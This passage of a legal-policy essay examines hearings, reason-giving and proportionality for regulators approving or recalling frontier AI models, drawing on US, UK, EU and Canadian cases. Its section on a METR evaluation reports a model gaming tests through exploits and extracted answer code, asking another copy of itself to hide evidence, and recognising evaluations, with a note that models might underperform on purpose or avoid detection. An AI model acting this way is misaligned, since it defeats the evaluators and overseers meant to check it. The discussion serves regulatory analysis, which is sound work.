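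The government argued that a warning would let companies hide their links to the Chinese state. Garcia replied that officials must give a "particularized" reason why warning this company would do harm, and that a general appeal to national security is not enough. Hesai was publicly traded and already on the list, so it had little new reason to hide anything. Garcia contrasted this with an older case in which officials seized a yacht without notice because the owner could have sailed it away.

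A model that runs only on its developer's servers is not much like the yacht. But a developer that learned the regulator was about to forbid the release of a model's weights could publish them that night, and no one could recall them. The regulator would therefore need the power to ban publication for a few days while it heard the developer.

The government also argued that Hesai had not said what evidence it would have offered, but the court refused to guess whether a hearing would have changed the decision. English and EU courts are less generous to challengers. English judges must normally refuse a remedy if the result would very probably have been much the same without the error, and EU judges annul a decision for this kind of error only if the result might otherwise have been different.

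Hesai's victory had little immediate effect because the court left the 2024 listing in place while the department reconsidered it. The department had also already listed the company again in June 2026. A developer could likewise win its case and still wait months for a new decision while its model stays off the market.

*Ralls* offers a developer little help if the whole case against its model is classified. In *Al Haramain v. Treasury* (2012), another federal appeals court held that officials should have considered giving a charity an unclassified summary of the evidence, or showing the evidence to a lawyer with a security clearance. Using a cleared lawyer could work for some AI companies. Anthropic, for example, had clearance for top-secret work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. A start-up probably would not have that clearance.

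In Britain, the Justice and Security Act 2013 lets judges consider sensitive evidence in a closed hearing, without the developer or its own lawyers. A special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance, represents the developer's interests. Once the advocate has seen the secret evidence, they can't discuss the case with the developer without the court's permission. This is a particular problem with technical evidence, because an advocate might read that the testers had used an unusual setting and miss that it invalidated the result, which the developer's engineers would recognise.

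How much a party excluded from a closed hearing must be told depends on what it stands to lose. In *AF (No 3)* (2009), the House of Lords held that people under control orders, which restricted terrorism suspects' movements, must be told enough about the allegations to instruct their advocates properly. The Supreme Court did not require this in *Tariq* (2011), where an immigration officer had lost his security clearance. It is unclear how a court would treat a developer whose model the government had blocked. Closed hearings concern only the court stage, but the government may also owe a company notice before it decides. In *Bank Mellat* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the government owed notice to a bank facing financial sanctions.

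### Weaker rights before a first release

The American constitutional right to a hearing applies only to someone with liberty or property to lose. A company facing a recall could point to its contracts with customers, since the D.C. Circuit treated valid contracts as property in *Ralls*. In an export case, the government could cite *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904), a case about imported tea in which the Supreme Court held that no one has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. That precedent would not fully cover the June order, which also applied to foreigners inside the United States.

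The government argued that Ralls had given up its protection by buying the wind farm companies without asking for clearance first, but the court disagreed. By the same reasoning, a developer that declines the voluntary review under the June executive order should still get a hearing before a later recall.

A developer applying to release a new model is in a weaker position. In *Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005), the Supreme Court said that a benefit is not property if officials may grant or refuse it at their discretion. A commission that can license whatever it considers in the public interest has that discretion. A vague mandate may therefore weaken an applicant's constitutional right to a hearing.

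English law also favours those who already have a licence. In *McInnes v Onslow-Fane* (1978), the court held that a man who had applied several times for a licence to manage boxers had no right to know the case against him, though the judge said that someone losing a licence would have that right. Legislatures often write hearings into licensing statutes, but if an AI statute omitted them, first-time applicants would depend largely on the courts.

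### The right to be heard in the EU

Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone the right to be heard before an EU institution takes an individual measure that would affect them adversely, whether or not they have property to lose. They can also see their file, subject to confidentiality.

The AI Act's more specific rule comes from product safety law. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reproduces the provision, which extends Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020 to developers of general-purpose models. Under Article 18, an authority must give a company at least ten working days to respond before acting against it. The authority can act sooner if the matter is too urgent to wait because of health, safety or another public interest that the law protects. It must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the decision.

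This matches the approach to the two hospital cases above. However, the minimum period was set with ordinary products in mind. Two weeks may be enough to check a kettle for an electrical fault, but repeating a long evaluation of a frontier model could take longer. The Commission can allow more time.

In cases that could end in a fine, the European Commission must allow at least 21 days for a reply to its preliminary findings. A developer could therefore get more time to contest a fine than a recall, even if the recall would cost it much more. This is sensible because recalling a dangerous model may be more urgent than imposing a fine. Before opening such a case, the Commission can also order urgent interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act.

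In cases involving fines, the developer gets the documents that the findings mention, with business secrets removed. The developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see the full versions but cannot share the contents. Because the developer chooses these experts, they are more likely than a British special advocate to spot a flawed test. This access does not cover the Commission's internal documents.

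### Customers and the people at risk

A recall also hurts customers. De Mooy points out that universities, health systems and banks learned without warning in June that a government decision could cut off a supplier they relied on. They probably had no constitutional right to a hearing. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the US Supreme Court held that nursing home residents had no right to be heard before the government withdrew the home's certification, even though they might have to move, because the decision affected them only indirectly.

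The burden of an approval falls on people exposed to the risk, such as the patients of a hospital that someone later attacks with the model's help. They usually get no notice, and a regulator could not identify them in advance. American constitutional law gives them little right to be heard. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), the Supreme Court held that officials could raise the taxable value of all property in Denver by 40% without hearing each owner. The Court reasoned that when a decision affects nearly everyone, people's protection is their power over those who make the rules. This reasoning is less convincing when the legislature has let a regulator decide how much risk is acceptable.

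The regulator also has a practical reason to hear from people other than the developer. A developer will correct any mistake that makes its model look more dangerous than it is, but has little incentive to correct one that makes the model look safer. If the regulator hears no one else, the errors that remain will tend to favour release.

Nuclear licensing gives neighbours a strong role. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, anyone whose interest a licence may affect can request a hearing, though they must raise specific objections and support them. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission let the operator vent radioactive gas without the hearing that local people had requested. The D.C. Circuit ruled in *Sholly v. NRC* (1980) that the hearing should have come first. Congress changed the law in 1983. If the commission finds that a licence change poses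 no significant hazard, it can now approve the change at once and hold the hearing afterwards.

Drug licensing gives outsiders fewer rights to be heard than power station licensing does. A company can demand a hearing if the FDA proposes to refuse its drug, but patients have no equivalent right when the agency proposes to approve one. They can speak at an advisory committee's public session, if there is one, or file a petition. A frontier model is more like a drug than a power station, since it has no neighbours and its developer wants to keep the details confidential before launch. But the victims of a cyberattack carried out with a model never agreed to its release, while patients generally agree to take a drug.

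Critics say that participation is slow and that organised interests dominate it. The Seabrook nuclear plant in New Hampshire received its construction permit in 1976 and its full operating licence in 1990, though financial problems and a dispute with Massachusetts over evacuation plans caused much of the delay. A frontier model could be obsolete long before such a process ended. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) found that businesses sent more than half of the comments on 40 federal rules, and that agencies tended to move towards what businesses wanted. In 2015 the FDA approved flibanserin, a drug for low sexual desire in women, after refusing it twice and after a lobbying campaign partly funded by the drug's maker.

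Open comment can also attract fraud. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 proposal about internet regulation were fake, including 7.7 million submitted by one college student. Current AI models would make such fakes much harder to detect.

The reply to the complaint about organised interests is that they take part even when the process is closed, as three large developers did privately on the White House framework. Open participation at least lets opponents see what the companies asked for and respond to it.

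Delay is a better objection, but it applies mainly to hearings on individual models. A regulator could take public comments once a year on its general criteria, such as whether a 1 in 500 chance of a serious attack is acceptable, and judge them by their evidence rather than their number. Fewer people could then take part in decisions on individual applications. Many American states already pay a consumer advocate to argue against electricity companies' requests for higher prices. An AI regulator could have a similar advocate with security clearance, who would read the developer's test results and argue for refusal or stricter conditions within the same 30 days.

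The EU gives some businesses a limited right to be heard. A company that builds products on someone else's model can complain to the European Commission about the developer. If the complaint led to a case that could end in a fine, the Commission must hear the company before dropping the case. But this right belongs only to businesses that use the model, so a hospital that had never used it would not be entitled to a hearing.

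## Giving reasons that the evidence supports

After hearing the developer, a regulator must decide and explain why. Suppose a commission refuses to license a model and says only that the model is "too dangerous". The developer cannot tell whether the problem is a weak filter, which its engineers might fix in a week, or the model's underlying abilities. A judge reviewing the refusal has no specific reason to check.

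### How far the duty reaches

The EU has the broadest duty to give reasons. Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires all legal acts to state their reasons, so the European Commission would have to explain an order to recall a model. The explanation must also accompany the decision. In *Michel v Parliament* (1981), the European Parliament had barred a man from a recruitment competition without properly telling him why. The Court of Justice annulled the decision and held that the Parliament could not correct this failure by explaining its reasons in court.

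The US Administrative Procedure Act requires less. An agency must briefly state its grounds when it denies a written application, but not when it grants one, so a hospital worried about a newly licensed model would get no explanation under this provision. Congress exempted export control from the provision.

American courts impose a stronger duty. They may uphold an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency gave, and the agency must state those grounds clearly enough that nobody has to guess at them. In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.*, the managers of a utility holding company had bought its shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission was reviewing its reorganisation. The agency stopped them from profiting because, it said, established court rulings forbade such purchases. The Supreme Court found no such rulings and rejected the order in 1943. The agency then reached the same result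 by relying on the statute's purposes and its own experience, and the Court upheld that decision in 1947.

Courts are less strict with other institutions. They uphold an Act of Congress for reasons Congress never mentioned, and an appeal court can affirm a ruling that was correct but made for the wrong reasons. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, an article in the Yale Law Journal, argues that the stricter rule for agencies reflects more than distrust of their lawyers. One explanation, given in the 1947 opinion, is that Congress gave the choice to the agency, so a judge who supplied a better reason would be making the agency's choice for it.

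English common law imposes no general duty to give reasons, but judges require them when fairness demands it. In *Doody* (1993), the House of Lords held that the Home Secretary had to give prisoners serving life for murder his reasons for setting their minimum terms. In *Dover District Council v CPRE Kent* (2017), the Supreme Court required a council to explain why it had allowed a large housing development in a protected landscape after rejecting its own officers' advice to shrink it. A British minister who cleared a model against the advice of the AI Security Institute's testers would probably owe a similar explanation. People put at risk by the model could rely on that duty as well as the developer, since a countryside charity brought the Dover case.

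Canadian judges reviewing an official's decision start from the reasons the official gave. In the Supreme Court of Canada's *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019), an official had cancelled the citizenship of a man born in Toronto whose parents turned out to be Russian spies. She relied on an exception for the children of foreign government employees, but did not deal with strong evidence that Parliament meant it only for families with diplomatic immunity. The Court ruled against her. Administrative Law Matters' *The Vavilov Framework II* quotes the majority's view that reasons, where the law requires them, are "the primary mechanism" by which officials show that a decision is reasonable. *Early impressions from Canada v Vavilov* describes the result as a trade in which officials justify their decisions and courts respect those decisions in return.

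Canadian courts have required officials to give reasons that the evidence supports. According to McCarthy Tétrault's *Back to Reasons First*, two courts found a minister's decision unreasonable in a case involving Canadian Nuclear Laboratories, but the appeal court criticised the lower court for examining the merits of the decision instead of the minister's reasons. Mondaq's *Don't Just Do It—Justify It* describes an immigration tribunal that lost in the Supreme Court partly because it relied on earlier cases without explaining why they still applied.

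### What courts treat as unreasonable

The classic English test comes from *Associated Provincial Picture Houses v Wednesbury Corporation* (1948). A town had let a cinema open on Sundays on condition that no child under 15 came in, even with a parent. The Court of Appeal upheld the condition. Lord Greene would have intervened only if the decision was so unreasonable that no reasonable authority could have made it. His example was dismissing a teacher for having red hair. Lord Diplock's definition of irrationality in the GCHQ case is a later version of the same test.

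English judges now also look for serious flaws in a decision's reasoning, even if the outcome is not absurd. In *R (Law Society) v Lord Chancellor* (2018), the High Court struck down a cut in criminal defence lawyers' fees because the government had relied on a statistical analysis with serious methodological errors. A regulator that refused to approve a model's release because of tests on the wrong version could lose on similar grounds.

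American judges apply a comparable test. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm* (1983) lists four failings that normally make a decision arbitrary. Each could easily occur in a decision about AI:

- The agency relied on a factor Congress did not intend it to consider. A commission with a mandate to prevent cyberattacks might refuse a model because running it used too much electricity.
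- It ignored an important aspect of the problem, such as evidence that the model had cheated in the tests.
- Its explanation contradicted the evidence. It might call a score conclusive when the testers had warned against relying on it.
- Its conclusion was too implausible to reflect expertise or a difference of opinion. It might declare a model able to shut down the power grid after the model had failed every hacking task.

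The facts of *State Farm* show which reasons judges will accept. In 1977 the agency expected car makers to fit airbags in 60% of new cars and automatic seat belts in the rest. By 1981 it knew that about 99% would have automatic belts, and that drivers could easily detach most of these permanently, so it dropped the requirement. Surveys had found that people with automatic belts wore them more than twice as often as people with ordinary ones. The Court accepted that the agency could discount the surveys, because the cars in them would not start until the belt was fastened and their owners had chosen to buy them. But it objected to dropping the whole requirement, because doubts about belts did not justify giving up on airbags.

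The agency had also cited uncertainty to justify its decision. The Court agreed that an agency may act when the evidence does not settle a question, but said it may not "merely recite the terms 'substantial uncertainty'". It must explain what evidence there is and how that evidence led to its decision. An AI regulator will constantly need to distinguish between acting under uncertainty with such an explanation and citing uncertainty in place of one.

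EU judges look for a manifest error when a decision rests on complex technical judgement. In *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), the Court of Justice held that this review must include checking whether the evidence is accurate, reliable, complete and capable of supporting the conclusion. An older case, from 1991, is closer to AI testing. The Commission had refused to let the Technical University of Munich import a Japanese electron microscope duty-free because an expert group believed a European one was equivalent. The Court held the refusal invalid, partly because the group lacked the necessary knowledge of chemistry, biology and geography. A panel of software engineers that judged a model's ability to design pathogens would invite the same criticism.

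A court can reject a decision that the evidence supports if the stated reason is a pretext. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Commerce Secretary had added a citizenship question to the census, saying that the Justice Department needed the data to protect minority voters. The Supreme Court held that the evidence could support his choice. But the record showed that he had wanted the question from early on and that his staff had looked for a department to request it, so the Court rejected the rationale as "contrived" (Buzbee 2020). Such findings are rare because officials seldom leave such clear evidence of a pretext, though a California court made one in Anthropic's case against the Department of War.

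The American test may not stay this demanding. In *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making*, Pierce (2026) defends *State Farm* but concedes that it has little basis in the text of the Administrative Procedure Act, which matters to the textualist majority on today's Supreme Court. When Congress passed the Act in 1946, the leading case on arbitrary decisions let a government lawyer supply a plausible justification in court. Pierce also doubts that the duty binds the President, who is not an agency under the Act. If a president rather than a commission decided whether to release a model, the developer might have no right to an explanation under administrative law.

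### Deference at the limits of science

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission told its licensing boards to assume that buried nuclear waste would release no radiation once the site was sealed, a prediction that nobody could test. The Supreme Court upheld the assumption without dissent in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). It held that a court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

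An AI regulator will want to quote that phrase, but the commission received deference partly because it had openly discussed the uncertainty and offset the optimistic assumption with pessimistic ones, such as that all the radioactive gases in spent fuel would escape before sealing. The Court decided *State Farm* 18 days later and saw no conflict between the two decisions.

Recent cases have kept both halves of this approach. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of a remote part of Utah. A lower court had faulted the government's environmental study for neglecting the extra drilling and refining the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed, and the majority told judges not to micromanage agencies' choices within a "broad zone of reasonableness". The statute only requires agencies to study environmental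 effects, so the ruling may carry less weight where a statute limits what an agency may decide.

A year earlier, in *Ohio v. EPA*, the Court had blocked a plan to reduce ozone pollution while the litigation continued. The EPA had worked out its emission limits for 23 states. Other courts then suspended the plan in about half of them, and the agency had not adequately explained why the same limits still made sense for the rest. Four justices dissented because they thought the majority had given too much weight to a point that commenters had barely raised.

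Judges therefore defer a good deal to agencies on what technical evidence means, but less on whether an agency dealt with an obvious problem. Bolinder (2026) adds that a court must first decide whether the agency had the legal power to act. If it did, the court should uphold a decision that the agency has explained and connected to the statute's purpose, even if the decision seems unwise.

### One model, three scores

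In June 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, tried to measure the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Its usual measure is the 50% time horizon. Testers give a model software tasks, record how long skilled people take over each, and estimate the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a time horizon of ten hours has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person ten hours, though the model may finish much sooner.

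GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. On one task it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out about the tests that would mark its work. On another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
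|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can reliably measure |

METR considered none of these measurements robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest figure puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

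If a commission restricted any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would avoid restriction under the first estimate but not under the other two. An official who wanted a particular result could choose the estimate that supported it, report the number accurately and still mislead the public. The regulator must therefore explain why it chose its estimate.

The right way to treat these runs depends on what the statute aims to prevent. If the danger is hacking, a model that breaks into a hidden test suite has demonstrated some of the relevant skill, and counting that run as a failure may understate the risk. Counting it as a success overstates the risk if the danger is that models will automate AI research, because the model did not do the research task. Discarding the runs also affects the result. It left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative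 about a very capable model, so the interval stretches to more than five years of full-time work.

The 50% success rate is also a choice. If a model has a 10% chance of success on each independent break-in attempt, an attacker who can make 22 attempts has about a 90% chance of getting in, but an attacker whose first failure alerts the hospital has only a 10% chance. A regulator would need to know which situation is more realistic before deciding what success rate should worry it.

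Wide uncertainty need not prevent a decision. In its earlier evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated the time horizon at between 75 and 350 minutes and still called the model a low-risk incremental improvement, presumably because even the top of that range was not alarming. The range for GPT-5.6 Sol was no help, so METR relied instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research.

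A regulator could reason in the same way, but it would have to admit how much its decision depended on each piece of evidence. The developer supplied the benchmark scores, and a trend is weak evidence about whether a particular model will depart from it. METR was working under a non-disclosure agreement. It reports that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on non-public information. METR also warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, so a regulator that cited the report as an independent clearance would be contradicting it.

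### When the model recognises the test

METR also observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. The International AI Safety Report, published by a large group of experts in February 2026, found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. A model that does this may behave better in a test than with customers, or deliberately perform worse on a dangerous task.

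Success in a test is stronger evidence about a model's abilities than failure. If a model breaks into a realistic copy of a hospital network, it can do so at least under those conditions. If it fails, the testers may have given it poor instructions or too little time, or the model may have held back. A regulator that clears a model because it failed the hacking tests should explain what the testers did to rule out these possibilities.

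Bad behaviour is even harder to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, and OpenAI reported attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed this behaviour, because OpenAI's monitoring would probably also catch something worse. METR added that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

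On that reasoning, both good and bad behaviour could count for or against a model. The argument is sound only if it rests on how well the developer monitors its models. METR does cite OpenAI's extensive monitoring of internal use and its policy of not training the model to make its written reasoning look innocent. A regulator that adopted the argument would have to say in advance what evidence would change its mind. It would also have trouble checking the monitoring. METR says this requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which ordinary testing before release does not provide.

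### Two statements of reasons

In the invented case, analysts estimated a 1 in 200 chance each year that someone would use a model for a $1 billion cyberattack. Suppose a commission with a mandate to prevent "unreasonable risk" has published a limit of 1 in 500 and refuses to allow the model's release. The table compares an inadequate statement of reasons with the outline of an adequate one. The test results are also invented.

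| What to explain | Inadequate statement | Adequate statement |
|---|---|---|
| Power and criterion | Release would not be in the public interest. | The Act allows refusal for unreasonable risk. The published limit is an added 1 in 500 yearly chance of a $1 billion attack. |
| Evidence | Experts carried out extensive testing. | The version intended for sale broke into 14 of 40 simulated hospital networks. The best model already on sale broke into 4. |
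| Choice of measure | The model has advanced cyber capabilities. | In 4 more runs the model got in through a fault in the simulation. These count as failures. Counting them as successes would raise the estimate to about 1 in 140 and would not change the outcome. |
| Uncertainty | There is substantial uncertainty. | The estimate is 1 in 200, with a range from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 50. The published policy uses the central estimate. |
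| Limits of the test | (Not mentioned) | The model mentioned being tested in 9 runs and got in on 3 of them, much the same rate as in the others. It may have recognised more tests without saying so. |
| Contrary evidence | The commission considered the company's submissions. | The company objected that nobody was defending the simulated networks. The commission accepted this and halved its first estimate of 1 in 100. |
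| Why this outcome | Refusal is necessary. | The company's filter blocked half of the attack requests, which would lower the estimate only to 1 in 400. The commission will reconsider if a filter blocks at least 60%. |

Even if every sentence in the inadequate statement is true, the commission could use the same text to refuse almost any frontier model, and a developer could respond to it only by seeking legal advice.

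The adequate statement still needs to show how the commission got from break-ins to a yearly probability. Suppose the analysts expect a capable group to try such an attack with the model once every five years. The model adds 10 successes in 40 runs, or 25 percentage points, and the analysts think that 1 in 5 successful break-ins would cause $1 billion of damage. Multiplying 0.2 by 0.25 by 0.2 gives a yearly probability of 1 in 100, which the commission then halved. No test of the model supports the estimates of how often groups would attack or how many break-ins would cause that much damage, so the company's lawyers should concentrate on those two.

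Full reasons do not make up for a vague mandate, because without the published limit another commission could accept every figure in the statement and still clear the model. The Supreme Court of Canada held that broad wording gives officials more leeway, while precise wording may leave only one reasonable reading. Orbea and Froude, in *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI*, quote the American census case, which described such policy choices as a "weighing of incommensurables under conditions of uncertainty", and a judge can only insist that officials do this weighing openly.

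The statement does make it harder for the commission to change its policy without saying so. In *FCC v. Fox* (2009), the Supreme Court held that an agency must acknowledge a change of policy and give good reasons for it, though it need not prove that the new policy is better. Some judges may accept an election as a sufficient reason. In *State Farm*, four justices wrote that a new administration may reassess costs and benefits in light of its own philosophy, within the limits set by Congress.

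Vague guidance also weakens this protection. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion* (2025), makers of flavoured e-cigarette liquids argued that the Food and Drug Administration had refused their applications because they lacked types of studies that the agency had earlier suggested might not be needed. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument because the agency's earlier guidance had been largely non-committal.

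### Reasons written after the decision

A sceptic will object that officials decide first and find reasons later. *Chenery* supports this objection, because the agency lost in court and then reached the same result with a better explanation.

Courts can at least require an agency to give its reasons when it makes a decision. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) concerned a programme that protected from deportation about 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children. The department ended the programme in 2017 because the Attorney General considered it unlawful. Nine months later a new secretary defended the decision with additional policy reasons, which the Court refused to consider. An agency may elaborate on its original reason or make a new decision, but it may not add new reasons to an old decision.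 Critics called this a useless formality. The majority replied that people cannot respond to a decision if its justification keeps changing.

The department's original reason was not enough, because the Attorney General had objected to work permits and other benefits, and the department had not considered withdrawing those while keeping the protection from deportation. It had also ignored people who had planned their lives around the programme. A regulator recalling a model would similarly have to consider the hospitals and banks that depend on it.

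The timing rule does not exclude insincere reasons that an official writes on the day of the decision. But the Canadian judges in *Vavilov* thought that drafting reasons makes officials examine their own thinking. Losing in court also sometimes changes the result. Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott reported in 1990 that when American courts sent decisions back to agencies, about 40% of the challengers eventually won major changes. After *State Farm*, the government brought back the requirement for automatic protection, and the Trump administration left office in 2021 without ending the immigration programme.

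AI strengthens the sceptic's objection, because an official can now have a model draft a plausible justification for any decision in seconds. The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* compares reliance on AI output to pretext, because the explanation a model gives may not be the real basis for its recommendation. Orbea and Froude want judges to look harder at an agency's use of AI when its mandate is broad or people's safety is at stake, and both conditions would hold for most decisions about frontier models. They see less danger in using AI to summarise documents or retrieve facts. A regulator could reduce the problem by requiring a named official to record, before any drafting starts, which test results persuaded them.

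In an emergency, officials who lack time for a full explanation can still issue a single page that names the danger, the test and the result, and preserve the test logs. American courts accept a fuller account of the original reasoning later, but the evidence must be on file when the official decides. Slaw's *Reasonableness of a Decision Absent Reasons* describes a Canadian permit dispute in which the authorities had given no reasons and had no expert evidence before them. The court excluded expert evidence submitted later and sent the matter back for a new decision.

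### Reasons that officials keep secret

A regulator cannot publish a working attack on a hospital network to prove that a model can produce one. If it must also withhold the test, the score and the comparison with other models, its published reasons may contain little more than an assertion that the model is dangerous, as with the June export-control order.

Much of an adequate statement could still be public. In the invented case, the commission would have to withhold the prompts and the design of the simulated networks. It could publish the 14 successes in 40 runs, the range of estimates, the company's objection and the reason for refusing a release with the filter, because none of these would help an attacker much. For a real model, officials might have to replace an exact score with a range.

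EU judges have insisted on specific reasons even in terrorism cases. In *Commission v Kadi* (2013), the EU had frozen the assets of Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom the United Nations had listed as an associate of al-Qaeda. The Court of Justice required individual, specific and concrete reasons, and held that judges must check that at least one of them is adequately supported. If security prevents the authority from disclosing evidence to the person, it can show the evidence to the court in confidence and give the person a summary. Kadi won because the EU produced no evidence to support the allegations against him.

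American law is less settled about disclosing the evidence for general rules, such as a licensing threshold. Federal appeals courts have long required agencies to reveal the studies behind a proposed rule in time for people to comment on them. Pierce recounts a 2008 case in which one of these courts made an agency disclose the parts of its staff studies that it had blacked out. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, agreed that precedent required this but wrote that the precedent had no basis in the statute. He now sits on the Supreme Court, where that precedent does not bind him.

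A secret statement of reasons is useful only if someone independent reads it. Where courts can review the decision, a judge may see the full version. Congress has largely exempted export controls from judicial review, so someone else would have to read the statement, such as an inspector general with technical staff or a congressional committee with security clearance. A statute could require the Commerce Department to give such a committee its analysis within a few days of any export-control order.

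## Choosing between release, conditions, delay and refusal

Evidence that a model is dangerous does not settle what a regulator should do about it. The regulator could refuse the release, delay it, limit it to chosen customers or insist on a better filter, and some of these measures cost the developer and its customers far more than others. European courts review this choice for proportionality. The usual English version of the test comes from Lord Reed's judgment in the UK Supreme Court's *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty’s Treasury (No 2)* (2013). A judge reviewing a ban on a model that helps people break into hospital networks would ask four questions:

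1. Is the aim important enough to justify restricting someone's rights? Preventing attacks on hospitals is, but protecting a local competitor is not.
2. Is the measure suitable, meaning rationally connected to the aim? A rule against selling the model to hospitals would do nothing to stop attackers elsewhere.
3. Is the measure necessary, or would a less intrusive one have served the aim acceptably well? If a filter would stop nearly all the attacks, a ban fails here.
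4. Does the good that the measure does outweigh the harm to the people it restricts?

At the fourth step, the judge counts only the benefit that the measure itself adds. Preventing attacks on hospitals might be worth billions, but if attackers could carry out 99 in 100 of them with other tools, the ban would prevent only one in 100.

### Where the test applies

In the EU, the test applies to every measure the institutions take, including a European Commission order to recall a model, but judges often apply it leniently. In *Fedesa* (1990), a case about a ban on hormones in livestock farming, the Court of Justice said it would overturn such a measure only if the measure was manifestly inappropriate to its aim.

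In Britain, the rights that usually trigger the test are those in the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects companies' property as well as people's. In *Tre Traktörer v Sweden* (1989), the European Court of Human Rights treated a restaurant's interest in keeping its alcohol licence as property. A developer facing a recall could rely on that case, but one seeking its first permission would find this harder because the Convention does not generally protect income that a company only hopes to earn.

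Parliament can also write the test into a statute, as it did in the Act at issue in *Bank Mellat*. Administrative Law Matters' *First Principles* notes Lord Reed's suggestion that Parliament knows the modern law when it uses the word "proportionate". On that view, the word brings in the whole test as English, Canadian and European courts have developed it.

American courts use something similar when the government restricts certain constitutional rights, such as free speech. In administrative law, however, they need a statute that tells the agency to consider less restrictive measures. The supply-chain statute in Anthropic's case against the Department of War did so, as did the 1976 statute on toxic chemicals, which required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to choose the least burdensome rule that gave adequate protection.

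The EPA spent ten years preparing a ban on most asbestos products and issued it in 1989. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban, partly because the agency had compared it with no regulation and had not properly assessed less restrictive measures. Congress removed the requirement to choose the least burdensome measure in 2016, and in 2024 the EPA banned the one type of asbestos still in use. A legislature that wants an AI regulator to show that each restriction is necessary should therefore limit how much analysis it demands, or a dangerous model could be obsolete before the regulator finishes.

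### Four options for one model

In the invented case, a commission refused a model that had a 1 in 200 chance each year of enabling a $1 billion cyberattack, partly because the company's filter blocked only half of the attack requests. Suppose the company returns with a filter that blocks 84% of them but also blocks some legitimate security work. The commission can now compare four measures.

| Measure | Yearly chance of an attack | Yearly benefit | Expected yearly loss | Benefit minus expected loss |
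|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release, without conditions | 0.5% | $12 million | $5 million | $7 million |
| Release with the filter | 0.08% | $11 million | $0.8 million | $10.2 million |
| Access for 100 organisations | 0.05% | $3 million | $0.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the aim is to keep the chance of an attack below 0.1% a year, the filter, access limited to 100 organisations and refusal all achieve it, but open release does not. The filter restricts users least of the three, so it is the necessary measure and refusal fails the test. If the aim is to keep the chance below 0.01%, only refusal is enough. A limit between 0.05% and 0.08% would lead to access for 100 organisations, and a limit above 0.5% would rule out any restriction.

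The commission can therefore make any of the four outcomes pass the necessity step by choosing its aim. If the statute set a limit of 0.1%, a court could strike down a refusal. If the statute refers only to "unreasonable risk", the commission sets the limit itself, and a court can hold it only to what it has published. Under its published limit of 1 in 500, or 0.2%, the commission would have to accept the filter. But if it had announced that it would reduce the risk "as far as possible", refusal would always be necessary.

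The balancing step gives the developer some protection against an extreme aim. Refusing the model instead of requiring the filter removes a 0.08% chance of an attack and gives up $11 million a year. This is worthwhile only if preventing the attack is worth more than $13.75 billion, but the analysts put the damage at $1 billion. The commission might have good reasons for such a high value, such as that patients would die, but it would have to state them. The filter is much easier to justify. It costs $1 million a year and removes a 0.42% chance of an attack, so it is worthwhile if preventing the attack is worth more than about $240 million.

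One reason for refusal might be the earlier analyst's estimate of a 1 in 20,000 chance of a $200 billion attack, which adds $10 million to the expected loss from open release. If the filter also blocks 84% of those attacks, it cuts that $10 million to $1.6 million, and release with the filter is still much better than refusal. But the few groups able to mount such an attack might also be able to get round the filter. The expected loss with the filter would then be $10.8 million, almost as much as the $11 million benefit. The commission should therefore test the filter against the most skilled attackers it can find, because the average blocking rate is a poor measure of how well the filter stops them.

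On these figures, giving access to 100 organisations is never the best choice when the commission weighs costs and benefits. It gives up $8 million more than the filter to reduce the chance of the attack by a further 0.03 percentage points. A commission that cared enough about the attack to accept that loss should refuse the model altogether. Limited access would do better if most of the 100 were hospitals and their software suppliers, who could use the model to fix flaws before attackers found them. The table leaves out attacks that the model would help prevent.

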